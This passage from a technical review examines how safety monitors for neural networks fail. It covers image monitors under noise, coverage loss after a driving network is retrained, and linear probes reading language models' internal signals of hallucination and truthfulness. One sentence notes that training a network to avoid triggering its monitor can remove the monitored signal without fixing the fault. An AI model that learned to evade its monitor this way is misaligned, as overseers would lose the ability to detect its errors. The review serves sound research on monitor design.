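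Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel value, the internal monitor flagged 6% of the network's errors and 46% of its right answers. On about 1,700 of the 2,212 images, the network was wrong and the monitor did not flag it, compared with 1,567 expected if alarms were independent of errors. The correlation between the two failures (phi) is 0.46, and the maximum possible with these totals is 0.82. The answers the monitor accepted were wrong 89% of the time, compared with 82% for all answers.

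The internal monitor flagged the network's right answers more often than its wrong ones in 5 of the 15 conditions: all three strengths of noise, the strongest defocus blur and, by a small margin, the middle strength of frosted blur. It did better than chance in the other 10, including the heaviest fog.

The image-statistics monitor can detect that an image is corrupted, but not whether the network will fail on it. Under the heaviest noise and in four other conditions, it caught every error because it rejected every image. Within most conditions, it was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it had been on ordinary images. Under light fog, it flagged 41% of the right answers and 37% of the errors.

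### When there is no box to check

The internal monitor is probably weak partly because it checks only the logits of predicted boxes. If the network misses the runway and predicts no box, the monitor has nothing to check. Dario and colleagues do not explain what it does in that case, but their other figures suggest that it usually raises no alarm.

On the ordinary images, the network found 78.1% of the runways and missed about 484. Of the boxes it predicted, 86.9% were correct, which implies about 260 incorrect boxes. Even if each incorrect box was in a different image with a missed runway, at least 224 images had no box, and each of these counts as an error. The internal monitor caught only about 88 errors in total, so it must have accepted most of the images without a box.

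These counts are approximate because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If the network missed 21.9% of the runways, at least 21.9% of the images should count as errors, but the reported error rate is 20.2%. Even at the lower rate, at least 187 images have no box, more than twice the number of errors the monitor caught.

This may also explain the results under noise. If noise often makes the network miss the runway, many of its errors produce no box for the monitor to check. Every right answer has a box, and noise may push that box's logits outside the recorded ranges. The monitor would then raise most of its alarms on right answers. Dario and colleagues do not report how many runways the network missed under noise, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

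If it is correct, many of these joint failures happen because the monitor runs only when the network has detected something, not because of subtle similarities between activations. The system could catch them by raising an alarm whenever the network predicts no box while the aircraft is within its approach range, where a runway should be in view. On these test images, this rule would never reject a right answer, because every image contains a runway.

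### How the mixture of images changes the comparison

Whether the image-statistics monitor is worth its false alarms depends on how often corrupted images occur. Suppose that 90% of images are like the ordinary test images and 10% have the heaviest Gaussian noise. Combining the published results in those proportions gives:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors flagged | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
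| None | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Internal | 11% | 15% | 25.0% |
| Image statistics | 27% | 45% | 19.9% |
| Both | 35% | 55% | 18.0% |

The image-statistics monitor now performs much better than the internal monitor. It gains by rejecting the group in which most answers are wrong, as it did with the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the opening section. On ordinary images alone, though, the internal monitor accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about half as many images as the image-statistics monitor.

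Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out corrupted images first and then using the internal monitor on the rest, and their results support that order. But they tested only one small network with one simple internal monitor, which reads only the logits. Their results therefore don't show whether a monitor that reads earlier layers would also fail under noise, or how many of the joint failures would disappear if the monitor read a retrained copy of the network.

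## How further training of the network changes what a monitor catches

The runway results describe one network and its monitors at one moment. Developers often keep training a network after building a monitor for it, and may not update the monitor. Even if the new version of the network makes fewer mistakes, the monitor may catch a smaller share of them. In one driving simulation, this loss cancelled out the improvement, leaving the system no safer overall.

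### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Coverage is an average over the network's failures, so it changes when the failures change, even if nobody touches the monitor. Suppose that a driving network causes two kinds of crash. Its monitor would prevent 90% of crashes into something straight ahead, but only 30% of crashes with something approaching from the side. The table compares three versions of the network over the same distance:

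| Version of the network | Crashes ahead, no monitor | Crashes from the side, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 78% | 22 |
| Better ahead | 20 | 20 | 60% | 16 |
| Better ahead, worse at the side | 20 | 30 | 54% | 23 |

Training that only reduces frontal crashes lowers the coverage from 78% to 60%, but the car is still safer. The benefit is small because the monitor would have prevented most of those crashes anyway. If the same training also adds ten side crashes, the network alone crashes half as often as the original, but the monitored car crashes slightly more than before. Lower coverage is therefore harmless in itself. Training makes the monitored car less safe when it increases the number of failures the monitor misses, and a lower overall error rate can hide that increase.

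Popov and Strigini show that improving a program is sure not to make the system worse only if the change corrects some failures without causing a failure on any input that the program previously handled correctly. Further training of a neural network is not guaranteed to meet this condition, because it adjusts weights that affect the answers to many inputs.

Overall coverage is the average of the coverage for each kind of input, weighted by the number of failures of that kind, which depends on the network. Weighting by how often each kind of input occurs can give the wrong overall figure. If hazards ahead and hazards at the side were equally common, it would give 60% for all three versions in the table.

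### A driving network at five stages of training

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated city. Their network learned by trial and error to turn sensor readings directly into driving commands. They saved it at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor, a program with no machine learning. The monitor had a laser-ranging sensor that the network did not use. It compared successive scans to estimate the relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking if the car was too close to stop safely.

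Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 trips at four traffic levels with four random seeds each. A trip ended at its destination or at the first crash. Terrosi and colleagues recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it with emergency braking enabled only in the last two seconds before the crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that this braking prevented. The table gives crashes per kilometre:

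| Stage | Default traffic: no monitor | Coverage | With monitor | Twice as many vehicles: no monitor | Coverage | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

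From stage 1 to stage 2 in default traffic, the network's crash rate nearly halved and the monitor's coverage stayed at 76%, so the monitored car's crash rate fell by the same proportion. From stage 2 to stage 5, the monitored car's crash rate stayed at about 12 per 100 kilometres. The network alone would have crashed 50 times per 100 kilometres at stage 2 and 29 times at stage 5, but the monitor prevented 38 of those crashes at stage 2 and only between 16 and 17 at stage 5.

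With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. At all four traffic levels, stage 5 was the safest network without the monitor, and stage 2 was the safest with it.

At stage 5, the monitored car had 0.174 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage at stage 2 and assumed that it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. Engineers might be drawn to this assumption because estimating the network's failure rate and the monitor's coverage separately takes much less testing than measuring the complete car's rare accidents. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the whole system whenever the network changes.

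The evidence is stronger for the fall in coverage than for the increase in crashes. Each stage had 600 trips at each traffic level, and a trip could contain at most one crash, so by a rough calculation the 18% increase is at most about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the increase is 13%, or at most about 2.4 standard errors. The fall in coverage in default traffic would be about seven standard errors if every trip had ended in a crash, and about four if a third had.

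This monitor shared neither sensors nor weights with the network. Separate sensors can protect a monitor from the network's collisions, but training the network can still change which failures are left for the monitor to catch. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, training changed the network's difficulty function and therefore the covariance.

The false-alarm rate also depended on the network. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, it rose from 0.4% at stage 1 to 0.8% at stage 5. If this is a share of simulation steps, as it appears to be, the stage 5 car would have had a false alarm every 12 or 13 seconds on average. These alarms had no effect in the experiment because the monitor could brake only just before a crash that was already on record. It could therefore prevent crashes but never cause one, such as a rear-end collision after a sudden stop.

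Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can happen, and do not expect the numbers to apply to real vehicles. Even at stage 5, their network crashed about every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. They also studied only one sequence of training, so the results can't show how often further training would lower coverage, or by how much.

The way developers collect training data could make the effect more common. They learn most easily about failures that the monitor flags. If they retrain the network mainly on those, the monitor will miss a growing share of the remaining failures. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further, but leave the question open. More generally, training a network to avoid triggering its monitor can remove the signal the monitor detects without fixing the underlying fault.

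### When the monitor's readings change too

The laser-based monitor responds to a given pair of scans the same way whatever the network has learned, but an internal monitor's readings change with the network's weights. After further training, an internal monitor might accept an image it used to flag, even though the network still gets that image wrong. Joint failures could therefore increase even if the training corrected some errors and introduced none, so Popov and Strigini's guarantee no longer holds.

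Further training can also make the monitor's stored activations out of date. Suppose training doubled every activation in the second-to-last layer and halved the final layer's weights. The network's answers and softmax confidences would stay the same. But a monitor that measured straight-line distance to activations stored before the change would raise false alarms, because familiar images would now produce activations far from all the stored ones.

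Refitting the monitor to the new network solves that problem and restores the intended rate of false alarms on familiar images, but not the old miss rate, which depends on where the new network places unfamiliar images among its activations.

### Whether more accurate networks are easier to monitor

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found evidence that more accurate networks make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. They trained small networks on some of the classes in several image datasets and used the other classes as unfamiliar inputs. The correlation between a network's accuracy on the familiar classes and its AUROC for detecting new ones was 0.95.

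Part of that correlation probably arises because some datasets are easier than others for both tasks. But Vaze and colleagues also compared networks of different designs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. There the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the familiar ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among networks of the ResNet design, it was at least 0.99. One vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the classes treated as new.

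Vaze and colleagues suggest that better classifiers have more trustworthy confidence, which makes low confidence a better sign of a new class. But training can make a network's confidence match its accuracy on the kinds of images it was trained on without ensuring that its confidence is low on other kinds.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the effect of training more carefully by comparing 56 networks with the same design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They fitted 21 monitors to each network and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

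Detection improved with accuracy only up to the 76.2% reached by the original ResNet-50 recipe. In that range, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Most of the networks in the range had received adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and often lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones. Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. This weak average trend hides large differences between recipes. The last two columns of the table are averages over all the monitors and sets of unfamiliar images, and the miss rates are for thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images:

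| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.2% | 74.5% | 71% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 41% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 53% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 63% |

AugMix trains on mixtures of altered versions of the same image, while MixUp blends two different images and their labels. The resulting networks are equally accurate, but the share of unfamiliar images that the monitors missed was 12 percentage points higher with MixUp. TorchVision 2, a newer training recipe from a widely used software library, produced the most accurate of the 56 networks. The monitors' AUROC on that network was about the same as on an adversarially trained network that misclassified 44% of familiar images.

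Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely. In MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, these techniques compressed the activations and narrowed the range of the highest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. As in feature collapse, a change that helps classification removes differences that a monitor depends on.

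Switching to a more accurate network can increase the total number of joint failures. Suppose a developer replaces the AugMix network with the TorchVision 2 network, and the monitor performs as in the table but flags none of the errors on familiar images. Errors on familiar images fall by 3.3 percentage points, while misses on unfamiliar images, which are all joint failures, rise by 22 points. The switch then reduces joint failures overall only if less than about 13% of the inputs are unfamiliar. A developer who chose the best monitor for each network might get a different result, since the table averages good monitors with bad ones.

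These findings are hard to reconcile with an experiment by Vaze and colleagues in which longer training, stronger image alterations and other refinements improved both accuracy and detection. They used a small network with only 20 familiar classes, so it may still have been in the range where better classification helps detection. Krumpl and colleagues similarly note that earlier studies often covered networks of low or moderate accuracy, or mixed networks of different designs. Many also tested few scores besides softmax confidence, whose performance rises especially steeply with accuracy when accuracy is low.

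### Choosing a monitor for a particular network

Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much each part of their experiment contributed to the variation in AUROC. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the combination of network and monitor for 21%, and the choice of monitor alone for only 7%. Detection performance, like coverage in the driving simulation, depended heavily on which monitor was paired with which network.

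Some monitors depended on the training recipe much more than others. ReAct, which limits unusually high activations before computing a score, was close to its best with the original ResNet-50 recipe and often much worse with newer ones. Its developers probably tuned it to the activations that the original recipe produces. The Gram score, which is based on which features are active together, was more stable. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower with the newer recipes than with the original.

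Although the Gram score detected unfamiliar images consistently across retraining, it did not detect the network's ordinary errors. Krumpl and colleagues tested how well scores separated right from wrong answers on familiar images. The average AUROC was 85% for softmax confidence, 63% for the nearest-neighbour score and 50%, no better than chance, for the Gram score. A designer who chose the Gram score for its stability would need another monitor for those errors.

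The benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggests that measuring neural collapse can help tell which monitors suit a newly trained network. Neural collapse is the tendency of each class's activations to gather tightly around their average during training while the final layer's weights line up with those averages. Networks with similar measurements of collapse tended to have similar rankings of monitors, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Monitors based on class averages or on the boundaries between classes did better when the collapse was stronger. They also cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but made networks worse at handling altered inputs.

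Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used these measurements to predict a shortlist of about 8 of the 22 monitors for each new network, without using any unfamiliar images for that network. The gap in performance between the best monitor on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by using the strongest single monitor for every network. However, a shortlist has about eight chances to include a good monitor, and random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the improvement. A designer would still have to choose one monitor from the list.

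Predictions fitted to one convolutional design worked on another. But for ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

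## Language models' internal signals of what they do not know

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can decline to answer. In some models, whether this happens depends partly on an internal signal that a name is familiar. A monitor can read the same signal. If the signal is wrong, the model may invent an answer and the monitor may accept it.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Every layer produces a list of activations for each token. To find out whether these contain a sign of error, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations behind answers already labelled right or wrong. The linear probe that Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attach to a model computes

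p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one token, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe therefore measures how far the activations lie along a single direction. "Hallucination" is the usual name for what it looks for, a fluent answer that is false.

### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for a familiarity signal in two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations at the end of each name into features, and compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost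 only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of name. One "unknown" feature responded to the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The clearest features were in the middle layers.

These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, but on average it reduced refusals only slightly. The "unknown" feature also weakened later layers' attention to the name, which carries facts about the name to the position where the answer begins.

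Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, followed which features strengthened or suppressed others, and checked the result by changing features in the original. When a user asks which sport a person plays, the circuit works roughly as follows:

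1. The question-and-answer format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the features from the first two steps, and the model answers.

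Step 3 happens for Michael Jordan, and Claude answers "Basketball", but it does not happen for the made-up name Michael Batkin, and Claude apologises. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

Some experiments did not fit the circuit. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

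### A familiar name with a missing fact

The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and Claude eventually declined. Claude declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

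A monitor that read these features would find signs of familiarity in the Karpathy case and might accept the invented title, though this is an inference, because Lindsey and colleagues did not test a monitor. In a simplified version of the circuit, let k be the strength of the familiarity signal. The model answers if k is above r, and the monitor accepts the answer if k is above t. If t is no higher than r, the monitor accepts every answer the model gives, so its coverage is zero. If t is higher than r, the monitor flags all answers for which k is between r and t, whether right or wrong. It might then catch the Karpathy error, because the signal was weaker than for Jordan, but it would also flag right answers about moderately famous people. If two names are equally familiar, no threshold can separate a right answer about one from an invented answer about the other.

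Whether a model answers or declines depends on more than how familiar the subject is. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested questions about made-up subjects, which a model should always decline. It reports that some kinds of question tended to draw an invented answer and others a refusal, depending on how regularly the model represents the relation being asked about. The signal can also err toward caution. According to a follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking Claude to play a child strengthens an "I don't know" feature even for a question it can answer.

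Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. The study used four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and lists of famous, obscure and made-up athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Before the model had produced any of its answer, a linear probe separated famous names from made-up ones with an AUROC of at least 99% at every model size. Accuracy was far lower. The table counts the famous athletes for whom a model's sampled answers met two standards:

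| Model | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A monitor that detected familiarity perfectly would accept the answers about all 42 athletes. The smallest model failed even the lenient standard for 36 of them, and the largest failed it for nine. The strict standard exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it required five correct answers out of five and made no allowance for answers cut short.

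Unlike Claude, these models hardly used the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or made up, they declined twice and hedged once. A monitor that measured familiarity could therefore catch many of their fabrications about unknown athletes. Detecting wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. One probe reached 93% on the largest model, but results varied widely between models and standards, and 42 athletes are too few for a firm conclusion.

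Newer models also treat some unknown names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names as belonging to a specific person. The test covered only the models' written answers, so it does not show whether their activations contained the same mistake.

### Two kinds of invented answer

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. A model may have seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together so often that it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, and it produces this error in much the same way as a correct fact. When asked about a person absent from its training data, the model uses a different process, closer to guessing a plausible answer.

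They tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the person's name to the end of the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

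Cheang and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind separately. The probes in the first two rows had training examples of the kind of error they had to find. All figures are AUROCs for separating errors from right answers:

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 69% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
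| Attention to the name | 58% | 92% | 58% | 87% |
| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% | 46% | 89% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 62% | 84% | 62% | 84% |

At one threshold, a probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. Since half of the test answers were wrong, 13% of the answers it did not flag would be wrong in the unassociated test and 37% in the associated one.

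Associated errors were most common for well-known people. For subjects with the most-visited Wikipedia pages, 52% of LLaMA's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For those with the least-visited pages, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, the errors that are hardest to detect may therefore make up a larger share of the answers they see than of the answers in the whole dataset.

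Further training did not remove the difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. If the same rates held for the most visited subjects, the share of its answers that were wrong would fall from 48% to 31%, and associated errors would rise from 29% to 62% of all errors.

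The experiment's sorting rule partly determines its result, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average right answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same resemblance in the activations at the name and at the end of the question. A second weakness is that the probes appear to have read activations from before the answer. According to Brzezinka's summary, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in the answer's tokens, so a probe that read those might catch more associated errors.

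### What activations reveal beyond the answer

Obeso and colleagues trained probes that read the answer's own tokens to flag false names, dates and citations in long answers. The training labels came from a version of Claude that could search the web. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, their linear probe had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. At thresholds where each method wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, the probe caught 65% of the false ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. Adding small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers raised the probe's detection rate to 72%.

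These figures depend on imperfect labels. In a test with planted errors, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues also list false links between real things as a limitation of their approach. The Karpathy error is an example, since both the researcher and the paper exist. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes not yet reliable enough for practical use, because a worthwhile reduction in invented answers meant losing about half of the correct ones.

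Other experiments show that activations can contain the right information when the answer is wrong. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce one of about 50 values. When it chose wrongly, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a model's activations clearly indicated when its input was corrupted, but its answers did not use this information.

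A monitor may be able to recover most of this information without activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with models' own verdicts on whether an answer was correct. Most of the probes' advantage came from the models' poor cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", which can be corrected using the output scores alone. Information found only in the activations added a modest 0.8 to 7.6 percentage points of AUROC, which is still more than CANARY's average gains over softmax confidence for image classifiers.

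Probes partly detect how hard a question is, as Ashuach and colleagues' comparison of three models also suggested. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, activations did little to improve predictions of which questions a model would get wrong, once those predictions accounted for each question's difficulty. Activations could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model detected errors in another model's text almost as well as in its own, so a second model might be able to check the first.

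### Probes on new topics

A probe can also fail because it learned a shortcut from its training examples. If right answers in one dataset tend to be shorter, for instance, the probe may learn to measure length. *PARALLAX* (2026) examines how such features of a benchmark's text can produce high scores without any internal signal of truth.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word was any help by itself. They trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The table compares the AUROCs with those of ordinary probes,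 which learn directly from answers labelled right or wrong:

| Model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 65% | 74% | 54% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 68% | 59% | 57% |

On TriviaQA, the ordinary probes did better than the balanced probes for Gemma and Llama, so a test on familiar questions would have favoured the probes that transferred less well. The balanced labels may not explain the whole improvement, because the two methods also read different tokens. Even the balanced probes were weak on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects.

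Other probes have transferred even less well. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 39% and 66% on other question sets. Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC for Qwen2-7B on unseen sets from 66% to 90.5%.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. Let d be the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers on a new task. A linear probe with weights w then separates the two groups by an average of

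w · d = ‖w‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and d. The directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so cos θ was close to zero and the probe barely reacted, however large d was. This differs from a collision, because the activations do contain the information and a probe trained on the new task could use it.

How well a probe transfers depends on how the new data differ from its training data. With Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 95% when probes were trained and tested on the same type of statement, and good transfer among five types of truth. Those probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model says what the user wants to hear, but a probe trained on every type worked on all of them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that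 probes for medical questions failed on negated statements and on data from a different source, but mostly still worked when the language changed between formal and everyday. Training on more types of data helps, but it requires examples of the types of error that the designer expects.

### Whether the missed errors are the confident ones

In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA gave its associated errors about as much probability as its right answers, so answer probability had an AUROC of 49%, about the level of chance. A probe of the last token's activations reached 69% on the same errors, so it still caught some that answer probability missed.

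In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found a group of confident errors that probes catch much better. They took questions that versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma had answered correctly six times out of six, and changed the wording around them, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. After the change, 3% to 14% of the answers were wrong. Llama, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox. Depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty, 9% to 43% of these errors were confident.

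Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain worked well on errors overall but much less well on confident errors. Linear probes applied at the end of the answer did only slightly worse on confident errors. Simhi and colleagues improved the probes by raising confident errors to 65% of the wrong answers used in training, but the probes still missed many of them.

The difference may depend on whether the model has learned the right fact. Simhi and colleagues selected questions for which it had, so the activations could contain evidence against the wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues did not check this, and many of their associated errors may have come from models that had learned only the misleading association. If so, a probe can catch a confident error when the model has learned the right fact but does not use it, and is likely to miss the error when the name is familiar but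 the model has not learned the fact. No experiment has compared the two cases with the same model and probe.

Stronger models may often make errors even when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked a Claude model to choose between two scientists and separately asked it for the facts needed to decide. In one setting, Claude got both facts right in 61% of the cases where it chose wrongly. The test did not read Claude's activations, so it can't show whether a probe would have caught those errors.

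Results on reasoning problems are similar. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a solution is correct, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probe missed 47% to 49% of the failures classed as near misses and 72% to 80% of those classed as capability gaps. Unlike an unknown name, a missing skill apparently leaves no clear trace in the activations.

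## Monitors that use other inputs, other networks or fixed rules

A collision in the guarded network's activations cannot mislead a monitor that never reads them. An external monitor may still miss the same inputs for other reasons, such as having learned from the same photographs or receiving the same blurred image. Designers can remove these common causes by moving the monitor further from the network:

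| The monitor uses | Common cause removed | Common causes left |
|---|---|---|
| Another training run of the same design | Accidents of the random seed | Architecture, training data, sensor |
| Another architecture | What one design tends to discard | Training data, sensor |
| Another training set | Gaps and shortcuts peculiar to one dataset | Sensor, gaps that both datasets have |
| Another sensor | Information that the first sensor does not record | Situations that are hard for both sensors |
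| A hand-written rule | Mistakes learned from data | Cases that the designers overlooked, and the sensor if the rule uses the same one |

### Another training run

A monitor can use a second network's score for how unfamiliar an input looks, or it can compare the two networks' answers and raise an alarm when they differ. As with two programs, the comparison misses an error only when both networks give the same wrong answer.

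Running the same trained model twice often produces the same error. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports on six models that had to follow paths through an image and output a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Retraining with a new seed goes further. A deep ensemble is a group of networks that share a design and training data but start from different random weights. Engineers often take disagreement among the members as a sign of an unfamiliar input, on the theory that training makes the members agree only on inputs like the training data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five copies of ResNet-50 trained on 200 classes of photographs. They measured disagreement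 as

H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities),

where H is the entropy of the class probabilities.

With two members and two classes, the disagreement is 0.64 if one member gives 99% probability to the first class and the other gives 99% to the second. It is zero if both give 50% to each class, even though neither favours either class. It is also zero if both give 99% to the same wrong class, which is the joint failure.

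The table gives the share of unfamiliar images missed, averaged over nine collections, with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images:

| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (averaged over members) | 62% | 57% |
| Energy (averaged over members) | 48% | 43% |
| Disagreement | – | 79% |

Disagreement among the copies did worse than the entropy of a single network. The copies were mostly unsure about the unfamiliar images, so their predictions could not differ much. Averaging their scores helped, because different copies miss somewhat different images. But it took five times the computation and lowered the energy score's miss rate by only about four percentage points, so the copies probably miss many of the same images.

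*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members that converge on similar solutions show little uncertainty even if their shared prediction is wrong. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that a single, suitably chosen larger network can match an ensemble's gains in robustness and uncertainty estimates.

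### Other architectures and training data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers to see which differences in training make errors less alike. For their main comparisons they used only classifiers with 74% to 78% accuracy, so differences in accuracy could not explain the results. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with each of the others and counted the images that only one of the two got right. This count was lowest when the two differed only in their random start, and it grew when they differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset, in that order.

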